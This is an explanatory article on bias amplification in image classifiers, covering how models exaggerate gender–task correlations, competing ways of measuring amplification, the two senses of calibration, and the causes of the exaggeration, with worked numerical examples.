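# Calibrating predicted label distributions to prevent bias amplification

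## What is bias amplification, and what does it mean to calibrate a label distribution?

Bias amplification occurs when a machine-learning model learns a correlation from its training data and exaggerates it in its predictions. The correlation is usually between a group label, which records a demographic attribute such as gender, and a task label, which records what the model is meant to recognise, such as an activity or an object. In the standard example, from *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model to identify the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking images in the training data, but in only 16% of the model's cooking predictions. The researchers then adjusted the predictions to bring them closer to the training data, which raised the men's share to 20%.

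The abstract of the same paper reports this result by describing cooking as "over 33% more likely to involve females than males" in the training set, with the disparity growing to 68% in the predictions. Both figures are easy to misread; they are the gaps, in percentage points, between the women's share and the men's share.

| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 33% | 67% | 34 points |
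| Model's predictions | 16% | 84% | 68 points |
| Predictions after correction | 20% | 80% | 60 points |

The "33% more likely" figure is the gap in percentage points between women's and men's shares. The training set has two women for every man, not the four for every three that the phrase would literally mean, and the predictions have more than five for every man. *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (Jia, Meng and colleagues, 2020) describes the same example as a disparity of 30% that grows to around 70%, and those figures are also rounded gaps. The 67% in the first row of the table is a training rate, the share of training examples with a given task label (cooking) that belong to a given group (women). The model's predicted rate was 17 points higher, and the correction removed 4 of those points, about a quarter.

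### Reproducing a skew and enlarging it

Bias amplification is only the extent to which a model's predictions enlarge a skew in its training data. If women appear in 67% of the cooking images in the training set, a model that predicts women in 67% of cooking images has zero bias amplification, while one that predicts women in 84% has amplified the bias. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* that a value of zero does not make a model's predictions unbiased. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), which credits Zhao and colleagues with the first use of the term, notes that removing amplification lowers a bias only to the level already present in the training set.

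The correlation came from the data, but Zhao and colleagues attribute its enlargement to the model because they assume that the evaluation images follow the same distribution as the training images. Under that assumption, correct predictions would put women at about 67% of cooks, and anything beyond that must come from the model's mistakes. If women instead made up 84% of the cooks in the evaluation images, a model that predicted 84% would be right. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, note that a perfectly accurate model has zero amplification, and that amplification "cannot be solely attributed to the dataset".

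Mistakes amplify bias only if more of them go in one direction than the other. In a set of 100 cooking images, 67 of women and 33 of men, a model that mistakes 17 of the men for women and makes no other error predicts 84 women and 16 men. A worse model that also mistakes 17 women for men makes twice as many errors but predicts 67 women and 33 men, so it shows no amplification. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring of English language learners, states the general rule that the difference between a group's predicted rate and its true rate equals its false positives minus its false negatives.

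Hall and colleagues ran a controlled test of whether the model causes bias amplification. They took standard collections of small images, randomly divided the classes into "positive" and "negative", and inverted some of the pictures. Inversion is unrelated to what a picture shows, but the researchers could make it correlate with the label as strongly as they liked by inverting negative images more often than positive ones. Training and test images came from the same distribution. The trained networks consistently exaggerated the correlation when it was of intermediate strength. With the data held fixed, the amount of amplification changed when the researchers varied the network's depth or width, or the penalty that keeps its weights small. A training set with no correlation produced no amplification, so the amount of amplification depends on both the data and the model.

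The idea has spread well beyond photographs of cooks. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) studies it in diffusion models, a family of image generators, where the usual procedure is to generate many images of a class and count how many carry the correlated attribute. (Causal statistics also has a "bias amplification", which is largely a different concept.)

### The posterior distribution and the top prediction

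The numbers a classifier computes before it gives an answer help show where an overshoot can arise. Suppose a photograph shows a person at a stove, partly turned away, and a model scores three possible labels: 2.00 for "woman cooking", 1.78 for "man cooking" and 0.39 for "woman washing". A standard function, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, which gives 50%, 40% and 10%. The probabilities a model assigns to all possible labels for one input, like these three, are called its posterior distribution.

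Most systems output only the top prediction, the label with the highest probability. For this photograph, that is "woman cooking", and the output omits the 40% probability of "man cooking". This hardly matters for one image. But across a hundred equally ambiguous images, the posterior distributions would give women 56% of the probability assigned to cooking (50 out of 90), while the top predictions would label the cook as a woman 100% of the time.

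A skew can therefore be measured by adding up probabilities or by counting top predictions, and the two results may differ widely for the same model. The 16% for men in the cooking example is a count of top predictions. Jia and colleagues also measured the posterior distribution, reasoning that training fits the distribution to the data and the top prediction is only derived from it.

### Two meanings of calibration

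In this literature, "calibration" has two meanings. The older one concerns probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual definition, which is that among all predictions with confidence p, the proportion that are correct should equal p, for every p between 0 and 1. For example, of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. A user can then read the confidence as the probability that a prediction is correct.

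Zhao and colleagues use "calibrating" in a different sense. They adjust a model's predictions over a whole test set until the share of men among the people doing each activity, such as cooking, is close to the training rate. Wang and Russakovsky use the word in a similar way when they call a gender predictor well-calibrated because it predicts "man" at the same rate as men appear in the dataset. Research on recommender systems does too. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, trace that usage to a 2018 paper whose example is a viewer who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films and should receive recommendations in roughly the same proportions. A clearer name for this property is distribution matching, which means that the label rates over a collection of predictions equal chosen target rates. The property applies only to the collection, not to individual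 predictions.

Either property can hold without the other. In the earlier example of 100 cooking images with 67 women and 33 men, suppose the target is 67% women.

- One model cannot tell the images apart and gives each of them a 67% probability of showing a woman. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, because 67% of the images that received this figure do show women. Its top prediction is "woman" every time, so its label rate is 100% and misses the target by 33 points.
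- Another model labels 67 images "woman" and 33 "man", each with 99% confidence. Its label rate hits the target exactly. But only 50 of the 67 images it labels "woman" show women, and only 16 of the other 33 show men. Labels with a stated confidence of 99% are right 66% of the time.

In *Calibration*, an article on models that predict patients' risk of disease, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) rank several levels of calibration by strictness. "Mean calibration" compares only the average predicted risk with the overall rate of the event. "Moderate calibration" requires agreement at each level of risk, so that among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, 10 in 100 have or develop the condition. The overconfident model meets the first standard, since its average probability of "woman" is also about 67%, but falls far short of the second.

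In the first case, the model's top predictions miss the target, but its probabilities average exactly 67%. This follows from calibration. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proves that the average of perfectly calibrated probabilities over a dataset always equals the true label rate in that dataset. The proof groups the examples by the probability they received. In a group that received 30%, calibration means that 30% of the examples are positive, so the group's probabilities add up to its number of positives. The same is true of every group, and therefore of the whole dataset. Averaging calibrated probabilities thus gives the right label rate, even though counting the top predictions can give a badly wrong one. If the chosen target differs from the true rate in the dataset, calibrated probabilities will miss it.

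A method that corrects a model's confidence may therefore do nothing to correct how often the model predicts each label. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling was surprisingly effective at fixing overconfident probabilities. It divides all of a network's scores by one positive number, chosen on held-out data. This leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so each image keeps its top prediction and each label is predicted as often as before. Jia and colleagues note that their aim resembles this kind of calibration, but that its methods do not carry over directly.

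### The two tasks and the model behind them

The founding experiments used two image datasets. The cooking example comes from imSitu, a dataset for situation recognition, in which a model names an activity and who or what fills each role in it. *Commonly Uncommon* (Yatskar, Ordonez and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the task with a picture of a man carrying a baby. The activity is "carrying", the agent is a man, the item is a baby, the part of the agent doing the carrying is the chest, and the place is outside. The full dataset has about 125,000 images and more than 500 activities. Zhao and colleagues dropped activities that people do not typically perform, such as wagging, which left 212 verbs and roughly 60,000 images. The task label is the verb, and the group label is the noun in the agent role. The remaining data were heavily skewed even before training, with one gender making up at least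 70% of the agents for nearly 47% of the verbs.

The task is also hard. Yatskar and colleagues report that, on the full dataset, the baseline model chose the right verb for about 32% of the images in the development set, the portion held back for checking models. The men's 16% share is a share of the images that the model labels "cooking", which are not quite the same as the images that show cooking.

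The second task is object labelling on MS-COCO, in which a model lists the objects in a picture, such as a fork, a keyboard or a snowboard. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, gathered the dataset's images of everyday scenes from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The object labels do not distinguish men from women, so Zhao and colleagues took gender from the captions. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, had paid online workers to write five captions for each training image. Zhao and colleagues labelled an image "man" or "woman" if any of its five captions contained that word, and excluded images whose captions mentioned both. They also excluded objects that appeared with a man or woman fewer than 100 times in the training set, which left 66 objects. Both datasets treat gender as binary and record it as annotators perceived it, a simplification that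 Zhao and colleagues acknowledge.

For both tasks the researchers used a conditional random field, a type of model that assigns a probability to the whole set of labels at once, given the input. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* (Sutton and McCallum, 2010) shows why predicting each label separately can fail, using an example from text. "New York" is a location, but "New York Times" is an organisation, so the right label for "New York" depends on the label of its neighbour.

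In the imSitu model, the probability of a complete description y of an image i has the form

p(y | i) ∝ ψ(v, i) × ∏ ψ(v, e, n, i)

where v is the verb and the product runs over every role e and the noun n that fills it. Each factor ψ is e raised to the power of a score, so multiplying factors amounts to adding scores. The numbers for the person at the stove could have arisen like this. "Cooking" scores 1.50 as an activity, "woman as agent of cooking" adds 0.50, and "man as agent of cooking" would add only 0.28. The totals are the 2.00 and 1.78 from before. The picture supports the activity equally in both descriptions, and the pair score decides between them.

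Each pair score combines a part that depends on visual features, which a neural network extracts from the image, with a constant that the model learns for the pair and applies to every image. Because of that constant, "woman as agent of cooking" can have a higher score than "man as agent of cooking" before the visual features are taken into account. The MS-COCO model has the same structure, with one score for the person's gender and one for each pairing of that gender with an object in the picture. The correction by Zhao and colleagues shifts each pair score by an amount that is the same for every image, to move the predicted rates towards the training rates.

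## How is amplification measured, and can the measures mislead?

The cooking percentages are one instance of a score that Zhao and colleagues compute for every task label. For a task label o and a group g, the bias score is

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

where c(o, g) is the number of examples that carry both labels and the sum runs over all groups g′. For cooking and women, this is the women's share of the cooking images. The training labels give the training rate, b\*, and the model's predictions on new images give the predicted rate, b̃. The mean amplification averages the difference between them:

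mean amplification = (1/|O|) × Σ [b̃(o, g) − b\*(o, g)]

Here |O| is the number of task labels. The sum includes only the pairs in which the group has more than an equal share of the label's training examples, which for two genders means more than half. For cooking, only the pair with women counts, and it contributes 0.84 − 0.67 = 0.17. A verb whose skew shrinks contributes a negative number. If the mean is 0.05, the majority gender's share grew by 5 percentage points on average.

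Before any correction, the models of Zhao and colleagues gave these results:

| | imSitu (verbs) | MS-COCO (objects) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean amplification, development set | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| Share of labels with amplification | 45.75% | 65.67% |
| Mean where the training rate exceeds 0.7 | 0.072 | 0.081 |
| Mean amplification, test set | 0.042 | 0.040 |

(For the MS-COCO development set, the paper's text gives 0.036 and its results table gives 0.032.) Bias tended to grow most for labels that were already strongly skewed in the training data, and for some labels it grew much more than the mean. Men were 40% of the people serving in the training images and 12% in the predictions. They were 88% of the people tuning something in the training images, and the predictions contained no women tuning anything.

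Jia and colleagues replaced the counts with summed probabilities. If B is the men's share of the total probability that the model gives to men and women doing an activity, and b\* is the men's training rate, the amplification for the verb is

A = sgn(b\* − 0.5) × (B − b\*)

The sign function sgn is +1 for verbs with mostly men and −1 for verbs with mostly women, so an increase in the majority's share always counts as positive. On imSitu, mean amplification was 0.032 in the posterior distribution and 0.097 in the top predictions of the same model. The predicted rate differed from the training rate by more than 0.05 for 109 verbs in the posterior distribution and for 173 in the top predictions. Choosing a single label for each image thus roughly tripled the measured amplification already present in the probabilities.

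### Three faults in the 2017 measure

Wang and Russakovsky found three faults in how the 2017 measure scores the MS-COCO predictions that Zhao and colleagues released.

**The measure counts only positive correlations.** Suppose that in the data, 40 of the 50 people in group 1 do a task, as do 10 of the 50 in group 2 and 20 of the 30 in group 3. Group 1 makes up 57% of the 70 people who do the task and is the only group above one third, so only group 1 enters the sum. Suppose a model then labels group 1 correctly but predicts the task for nobody in group 2 and everybody in group 3. It has exaggerated the correlations for groups 2 and 3, but the measured amplification is zero because group 1 still accounts for 40 of the 70 predictions.

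The measure can also mislead when there are only two groups. If group 3 is removed, two models that each make ten mistakes can get different scores. One model predicts the task for nobody in group 2, raising group 1's share from 80% to 100%, and scores 0.2. The other predicts it for everybody in group 1, raising that share only to 83%, and scores 0.033.

**Unequal group sizes can reverse the sign of the 2017 measure.** MS-COCO has about 2.5 times as many images of men as of women, so men appear in about 71% of the images overall but only 56% of those with an oven. Ovens are therefore associated with women, but the 2017 measure associates them with men because 56% is more than half. The model exaggerated the link between women and ovens, and the men's share among its oven predictions was 10 points below the training rate. The measure's value was −0.10, which incorrectly indicates a reduction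 in bias.

**The measure combines two kinds of error.** Men appear in 70% of the training images with a keyboard and in 83% of the images for which the model predicted one. This rise could occur because the model predicts keyboards too often in images of men, or because it predicts men too often in images with keyboards. Comparing the predictions with the true labels shows which error occurred. Among images of men, the model predicted a keyboard in 0.20%, fewer than the 0.32% that contained one. Among images with a keyboard, it predicted a man in 78%, more than the true 70%. The error was therefore in predicting gender, and improving the object detector would not have fixed it.

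### A measure with two directions

The replacement that Wang and Russakovsky propose, directional bias amplification, has the form

BiasAmp = 1/(|A| × |T|) × Σ [y × Δ + (1 − y) × (−Δ)]

where the sum runs over every group a and every task t, and |A| and |T| are the numbers of groups and tasks. The indicator y is 1 if the group and the task occur together more often than they would by chance, that is, if P(a, t) > P(a) × P(t), and 0 otherwise. A model that exaggerates a negative correlation now gets a positive score too. The term Δ has two versions, and each gives a separate result:

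- From group to task, Δ is the rate at which the model predicts task t for people who truly belong to group a, minus the true rate of t among them.
- From task to group, Δ is the rate at which the model predicts group a for images that truly show task t, minus the true rate of a among them.

In the three-group example above, the group-to-task score is 0.178, where the old measure gave zero. The two models that made ten mistakes each score 0.1. Wang and Russakovsky also constructed a case in which 30 of 90 people in one group do a task and 20 of 30 in another. A model that predicts the task for nobody in the larger group and everybody in the smaller one scored −0.6 under the old measure, because most of the people doing the task were in the larger group. It scores 0.333 under the new measure, because each group's rate moved by a third in the direction of the existing correlation.

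The directional measure requires the true group and task for each new image, while the 2017 measure requires no correct labels for the new images, only the assumption that they resemble the training images. Wang and Russakovsky also advise comparing the directional measure's values only within one direction and one dataset, so a larger task-to-group value does not show that amplification is stronger in that direction than in the other.

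Common fairness metrics do not measure amplification. Suppose that 75% of the women in a set of images are painting, and that a classifier is always right about the men. If it makes as few errors as possible, it is wrong about 10% of the women whether it predicts painting for 65% or 85% of them, so the difference in accuracy between men and women is the same. Only the 85% prediction rate exaggerates the correlation, and the directional measure has opposite signs in the two cases. *BRIDGE the Gap* adapts the group-to-task direction of this measure to automated scoring. It calculates the gap in high-score rates between English learners and other students, and subtracts the gap in the labels from the gap in the model's scores.

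### What happens when the person is hidden

To test whether amplification differs between the two directions in practice, Wang and Russakovsky trained a network on MS-COCO images to predict 66 objects and the person's gender. They used three versions of the images: the originals, images with a noisy mask over the person, and images with a full mask over the person. They ran each condition five times. The figures after ± give 95% confidence intervals.

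| Measure | Original | Noisy mask | Full mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 measure | 0.0101 ± 0.0040 | 0.0141 ± 0.0080 | 0.0193 ± 0.0055 |
| Group to task | 0.0009 ± 0.0017 | −0.0042 ± 0.0014 | −0.0051 ± 0.0019 |
| Task to group | 0.0267 ± 0.0127 | 0.0425 ± 0.0089 | 0.0491 ± 0.0092 |

A mask hides most of the visual evidence of gender, so gender has less influence on which objects the network predicts, and amplification from group to task falls. But the network must still predict gender, and it now has to rely on the objects to do so. With a full mask, amplification from keyboards to gender rose from 1.6 to 31.2 percentage points. Not every object followed this trend; for handbags, amplification fell from 7.9 to 3.0. The 2017 measure combines the two effects, and it nearly doubled. A developer who relied on it would conclude that masking had made the network's object predictions more biased,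 when it had made them less biased.

The intervals for the noisy and full masks overlap on every measure, so the experiment does not establish a difference between the two masks. The rise in the 2017 measure from the original images to the full mask is also uncertain, because the two intervals just touch, but the fall in amplification from group to task is clearer.

### Variation between training runs

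Training starts from random values and presents the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. These models usually have almost the same accuracy, but their bias amplification may differ, because training rewards accuracy and equally accurate models can distribute their mistakes differently. Statisticians call the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect.

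Wang and Russakovsky demonstrated the problem on CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs. They trained three types of network, five times each, to predict whether a person is young or has a big nose. Average precision ranked the three types consistently, but the confidence intervals for bias amplification overlapped, so the results did not show which type amplified bias more. Changing the ratio of majority to minority examples in the training data, such as young women to young men, did produce differences large enough to stand out. They therefore ask researchers to report confidence intervals. Of the 48 fairness papers they surveyed from leading conferences, 25 gave at least one result without them.

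Fairness scores can vary within a single training run as well as between runs. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) reports large swings between epochs, or passes through the training data. The swings continued from epoch 100 to epoch 300, after accuracy had settled, while the F1 score, a standard measure of performance, stayed fairly stable. A developer who stops training a little earlier or later may therefore get a different fairness result. The decision threshold also affects the result, as Wang and Russakovsky showed by moving the cut-off for predicting "man".

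The original studies reported amplification without uncertainty intervals. Jia and colleagues measured 0.097 for the top predictions of their imSitu model, about twice what Zhao and colleagues had found with the same definition on the same dataset. Each figure comes from one trained model, so it is weak evidence of how much amplification a dataset or type of model generally produces.

### Averages that cancel

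Suppose men appear in 70% of the training images with a snowboard and in 90% of the predictions, while women appear in 70% of the training images with an umbrella and in 50% of the predictions. Amplification is +0.20 for the snowboard and −0.20 for the umbrella, so the mean is zero even though both predicted rates are wrong by 20 points.

*Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2022) showed with a real model that positive and negative amplification can cancel out in the 2017 measure. The researchers randomly assigned images of handwritten digits to two groups and coloured corner pixels to stand for attributes. One model had an amplification of +0.61 for one pixel and −0.60 for another, but the 2017 measure was approximately zero. The directional measure has the same weakness because it also averages signed values. On a version of imSitu with genders balanced for each attribute, mean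 amplification from task to group was 0.7 points using signed values and 11.9 points using absolute values.

The 2017 results appear to contain the same pattern. On the imSitu development set, 97 of the 212 verbs (45.75%) showed amplification, but Zhao and colleagues counted 154 verbs whose predicted rate was more than 0.05 from the training rate. At least 57 of those verbs must therefore have deviated in the other direction, with their skew reduced or reversed. These verbs offset part of the increases, leaving a mean of 0.050.

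Absolute values prevent the cancellation and make zero the clear ideal, but they do not distinguish a model that weakens a stereotype from one that strengthens it. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang accept this, partly because weakening a stereotype can also do harm. Women are 52% of the people typing in imSitu, and a model that predicts too few of them contributes to their erasure. Absolute values also make random error look like amplification, because chance deviations no longer average out. The researchers recommend reporting both signed and absolute values, and Wang and Russakovsky suggest giving results for each pair of group and task.

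### Skews that label counts miss

All the measures so far compare how often given labels occur together, and most require the model to predict gender, which many models don't do. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, therefore measured how much a model's outputs reveal about gender, which they call leakage. They trained a second network, the attacker, to guess the gender of the person in an image from the list of objects alone. Half the attacker's images showed men, so blind guessing would be right 50% of the time.

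The attacker guessed gender correctly 67.7% of the time from the true object labels in MS-COCO. A model's mistakes would normally hide some of this information, so for a fair comparison the researchers flipped true labels at random until they were only as accurate as the model's. This lowered the attacker's success to 60.5%. The attacker reached 70.5% from the outputs of a model that had never learned to predict gender. The amplification is the difference between these last two figures, 9.9 points.

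Wang and colleagues then removed images until each object appeared about equally often with men and women. After this, the attacker could predict gender from the true labels with only 53% accuracy, which is little better than chance. Accuracy from the model's outputs was still 63%, and amplification was 10.4 points. On imSitu, amplification was 20.5 points before balancing and 21.6 after. They suggest that the model relies on unlabelled features of the images. If children often appear in cooking images, and more often with women than with men, a model may use the children as a sign of cooking even when the cooks are evenly split between men and women.

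Part of the gap may instead arise because the attacker received the model's raw numerical scores but only yes-or-no values for the true labels, and numerical scores can carry more information. Leakage also gives a single figure for the whole model, without showing which objects are responsible or in which direction the influence runs.

A skew can also appear only when attributes are combined. In imSitu, most people unloading things are men, and so are most people indoors, but most people unloading things indoors are women, in images that often show laundry or dishes. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang extended both the 2017 measure and the directional one to every combination of attributes. In a test with the digit images, each pixel alone was evenly split between the groups, but one pair of pixels belonged to one group 80% of the time. The model raised that share to 92%. The single-attribute measures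 gave 0.0, while the extended 2017 measure gave 9.2 points. This extended measure still depends on annotated attributes and uses absolute values. It also includes combinations that occur only once with a group in the training and test sets, so a single image can change their rates a great deal.

Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, combined leakage with direction. For the influence of gender on tasks, one attacker predicts the true task labels from the true gender, and another predicts the model's task labels from the true gender. If their success rates are D and M, the measure is

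DPA = (M − D) / (M + D)

which always lies between −1 and 1. For the opposite direction, the attackers start from the true task and predict gender. As with leakage, the researchers first match the accuracy of the true labels to that of the model.

They repeated the masking experiment on 6,156 MS-COCO images with 12 objects, balanced between men and women. As they hid more of the person, the task-to-group score rose from 0.023 to 0.104. The 2021 directional measure stayed at exactly zero because the changes for men and women cancel. In balanced data, neither gender appears with an object more often than chance, so the formula gives both the same sign. Their shares always add up to 1, so any gain for men is an equal loss for women.

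DPA reports only the net effect over all groups and tasks, so opposite errors can still offset each other. It also treats data as unbiased only when every combination of group and task is equally common. If 50 of 200 men and 25 of 100 women get a job, both groups have a 25% chance, and the data count as unbiased under the 2021 measure. They count as biased under DPA, which may then understate what a model adds. Tokas and colleagues recommend the 2021 measure for such cases. When the test data differ from the training data, a measure that compares the two can also count that difference as amplification. Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, propose a measure called Scaled Bias Amplification to separate the difference between datasets from amplification.

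Captions need another approach because their meaning depends on more than which labels occur. For example, "He has a ball" and "He does not have a ball" mention the same gender and the same object. In *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) replace the gendered words in each caption with a blank and train an attacker to guess the gender from the rest of the sentence. They then weight the result by how common the objects and genders are to get a separate score for each direction. In one test, they chose human-written captions in which men and women appeared equally often with beds, frisbees and umbrellas, but with different verbs, such as "lay" for one gender and "sit" for the other. DPA and the 2021 measure detected no bias in these captions. The new measure gave 0.64 for a mild imbalance in the verbs and 0.89 for a severe one, where 0.5 means no bias.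 An earlier captioning measure also detected the imbalance, but it cannot separate the directions.

Nair and colleagues applied their measure to 13 captioning models. In all of them, gender had less influence on the objects mentioned than it did in the human captions. In eight of them, the objects had more influence on the gender than in the human captions. One of the eight used Equalizer, a method designed to make gendered words in captions more accurate. Compared with the same model without it, Equalizer lowered amplification from objects to gender from 27.4 to 25.5 (the maximum is 100) but raised amplification from gender to objects from −43.7 to −8.9.

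## Why does a model exaggerate a correlation it learned from data?

A model can exaggerate a correlation even when every probability it computes is right. Suppose a model gives each of 100 cooking images a calibrated probability that the cook is a woman:

| Images | Probability of "woman" | Women among them | Top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9 | 45 | woman |
| 30 | 0.6 | 18 | woman |
| 20 | 0.2 | 4 | man |
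| All 100 | 0.67 on average | 67 | 80 women, 20 men |

Women are 67% of the cooks, and the model's probabilities for "woman" also average 67%, but the model labels 80% of the cooks as women when it picks the most probable label for each image. It labels all 30 images in the second row "woman", although 12 of them show men. In total it labels 17 men as women and 4 women as men, and the difference is the 13 points of amplification. Given these probabilities, no other way of labelling the images would be right more often on average.

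### Forced choice

The amplification in this example comes entirely from having to choose one label per image. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on its size. If a model's probabilities are calibrated, the share of top predictions that go to a label can exceed the label's true share by no more than the model's expected error, which is the average of one minus the probability it gave to the correct label. For the 100 images, the limit is about 30 points and the actual excess is 13. A perfect model has no error and so no amplification, while the earlier model that cannot tell the images apart exceeds the true share by 33 points.

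Forced choice can also understate the majority. Suppose the model instead gave 60 images a probability of 0.95 and 40 images a probability of 0.25. These probabilities also average 67%, but the top prediction would be "woman" for only 60 images. Forced choice amplifies a skew when the images the model is unsure about lie mostly on the majority's side of 50%, as the 30 images at 0.6 do. A strong majority makes this more likely, because a model predicts the overall rate when an image gives it little evidence.

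Dong and colleagues found this pattern in a commercial file of about 261 million American voters. The vendor's model estimates the probability that each voter belongs to each of five racial or ethnic groups, and the file lists essentially the most probable one. In 48 of the 50 states, counting these labels gave fewer voters of colour than adding up the probabilities, and the shortfall tended to be larger where the white majority was larger. The labels instead overrepresented Asian voters in Hawaii and African-American voters in Washington, DC, where those groups are the largest. New Mexico was the only place where the labels underrepresented the largest group.

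A tiny difference between groups can become a total one. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, imagine a company that used to hire 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male applicants. It trains a model that knows only each applicant's gender, and it hires everyone whose predicted probability is at least 50%. The model's probabilities are exactly right, at 0.49 and 0.51, but the company now hires every man and no women. Plecko and Bareinboim call the change caused by rounding the "margin complement":

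M = (1 if S ≥ t, otherwise 0) − S

where S is the predicted probability and t is the threshold. M is +0.49 for each man and −0.49 for each woman. The gap in hiring, 100 points, is the gap in the probabilities (2 points) plus the gap in the margin complements (98 points). The second term can also be negative. If the probabilities were 0.95 for men and 0.55 for women, the company would hire everyone, and rounding would erase a gap of 40 points.

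### The best possible classifier

For one simple kind of data, a formula gives the exact amount of amplification. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, consider two classes whose features follow bell curves with the same spread but different averages, and whose features vary independently within each class. They define amplification as the predicted share of the majority class minus its true share. In the cooking example, the two classes would be female and male cooks. For the classifier with the fewest possible errors, they prove that

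B = 1 − p − (1 − p) × Φ(β + D/2) − p × Φ(β − D/2)

with β = −ln(p / (1 − p)) / D

Here B is the amplification and p is the true share of the majority class. D is the distance between the two class averages in standard deviations (called the Mahalanobis distance when there are several features). Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below z.

The formula is easiest to follow with a single feature, where the minority's average is 0 and the majority's is D. If the classes were equally common, the best cut-off would be D/2, halfway between the two averages. When one class is more common, an ambiguous example probably belongs to it, so the best classifier moves the cut-off towards the minority's average. β is the size and direction of that move. Φ(β + D/2) is then the proportion of minority examples on the correct side of the cut-off, and Φ(β − D/2) is the proportion of majority examples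 on the wrong side. Weighted by class size, the two add up to the predicted share of the minority.

With a majority of 75%, the formula gives these results:

| Distance between classes (D) | Minority examples recognised | Predicted share of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 75% |
| 2 | 67% | 79% |
| 1 | 27% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 99% |

At a distance of 2, the features separate the classes fairly well and amplification is only about 4 points. At 0.5, the cut-off lies almost two standard deviations beyond the minority's average, so the classifier hardly ever predicts the minority. If the two classes are equally common, β is zero and there is no amplification at any distance.

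Real data rarely meet these assumptions exactly, so Leino and colleagues tested a classifier built on them (Gaussian naive Bayes) on four public datasets that come close. Entering each dataset's majority share and class distance into the formula allows a comparison:

| Dataset | Majority share | Distance | Amplification from the formula | Amplification measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 56% | 1.87 | 1 point | 4 points |
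| Breast cancer | 63% | 1.81 | 3 points | 2 points |
| Diabetes | 66% | 1.15 | 9 points | 8 points |
| Drug consumption | 78% | 0.86 | 16 points | 12 points |

The formula predicts much more amplification for the two datasets where amplification is large than for the other two, though its individual predictions are off by up to 4 points. Amplification of this kind is a property of the problem, and a classifier that avoided it would make more mistakes.

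### Too much weight on weak evidence

Other amplification comes from a fault in what the model has learned. Leino and colleagues isolated one such fault using logistic regression. This method multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. They generated data in which the two classes were equally common, so that the best possible classifier would show no amplification. One feature was strong evidence for class 1 and another for class 0. The remaining features, 256 of them in one version, were all weak evidence for class 1, because each differed only slightly between the classes and had a lot of random variation.

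The researchers trained the model by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the error on a few examples at a time. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 training examples and averaged the results over 100 runs. The trained models gave the weak features too much weight, and because those features all pointed toward class 1, the models predicted class 1 too often. The excess grew with the number of weak features and shrank as the training set grew and the weights approached their correct values. In a cooking image, the weak features might be details of the room or the lighting that are slightly more common in pictures of women.

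The bias also depended on the training method. Logistic regression trained with a different algorithm, L-BFGS, showed a weaker bias, and under fewer conditions. A support vector machine, another type of linear classifier, showed little bias when trained with a method designed for it. When trained with stochastic gradient descent, it showed the same bias as logistic regression.

Leino and colleagues tested whether weak features cause amplification in real data by deleting the features that had the least influence on a trained model. In the "prostate" dataset, 51% of the examples belonged to the majority class, but the original model predicted that class almost every time, an excess of 47 percentage points. Deleting the weak features cut the excess to 10 points and raised accuracy from 53% to 90%. The best possible classifier could not have become both less biased and more accurate, so most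 of the original excess was a learning error. In a neural network that predicted whether annotators had called a celebrity's face attractive, deleting weak features cut the excess from 7.7 points to 0.2 and raised accuracy slightly. But in the "colon" dataset, it reduced a 23-point excess by only half a point, so weak features do not explain every case.

In the synthetic data, the bias arose because more weak features pointed towards one class than the other. The prostate data cast some doubt on whether this imbalance is necessary. Only 44% of the features there pointed towards the class that the model overpredicted, and deleting features until the two sides were equal reduced the overprediction by just 0.1 points. Overweighting weak evidence seems to have caused the bias in that case without a surplus of evidence for the majority class.

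### Overfitting and overconfidence

Jia and colleagues suspect that another learning error, overconfidence, is one of the main reasons the posterior distribution exaggerates the skew. As their imSitu model began to overfit, that is, to fit accidental details of the training images, its posterior distributions became more peaked, with more and more of the probability on a single label. They did not test whether this overconfidence causes the exaggeration, and they describe the cause as an open question.

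Suppose overfitting doubles the difference between the model's scores for "woman" and "man" in each of the 100 cooking images. The probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 for "woman" become about 0.99, 0.69 and 0.06, and the average over all the images rises from 67% to 71%. As the scores become more extreme, the average approaches 80%, the share of images whose top prediction is "woman". The top predictions do not change, just as with temperature scaling, so this kind of overconfidence can explain amplification in the posterior distribution but does not add to the amplification in the labels that users see.

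Overfitting may even have the opposite effect. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) studies classifiers that fit their training data perfectly, and proposes that their outputs on new data match the training distribution for every feature that the classifier can distinguish. If this holds for cooking, a network that has memorised training images with 67% women would label about 67% of new cooks as women, whereas the ideal classifier in the formula above, which always chooses the more probable label, would give a higher share. The proposal is also a conjecture, supported by experiments but not proved for classifiers in general.

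### Experiments with inverted images

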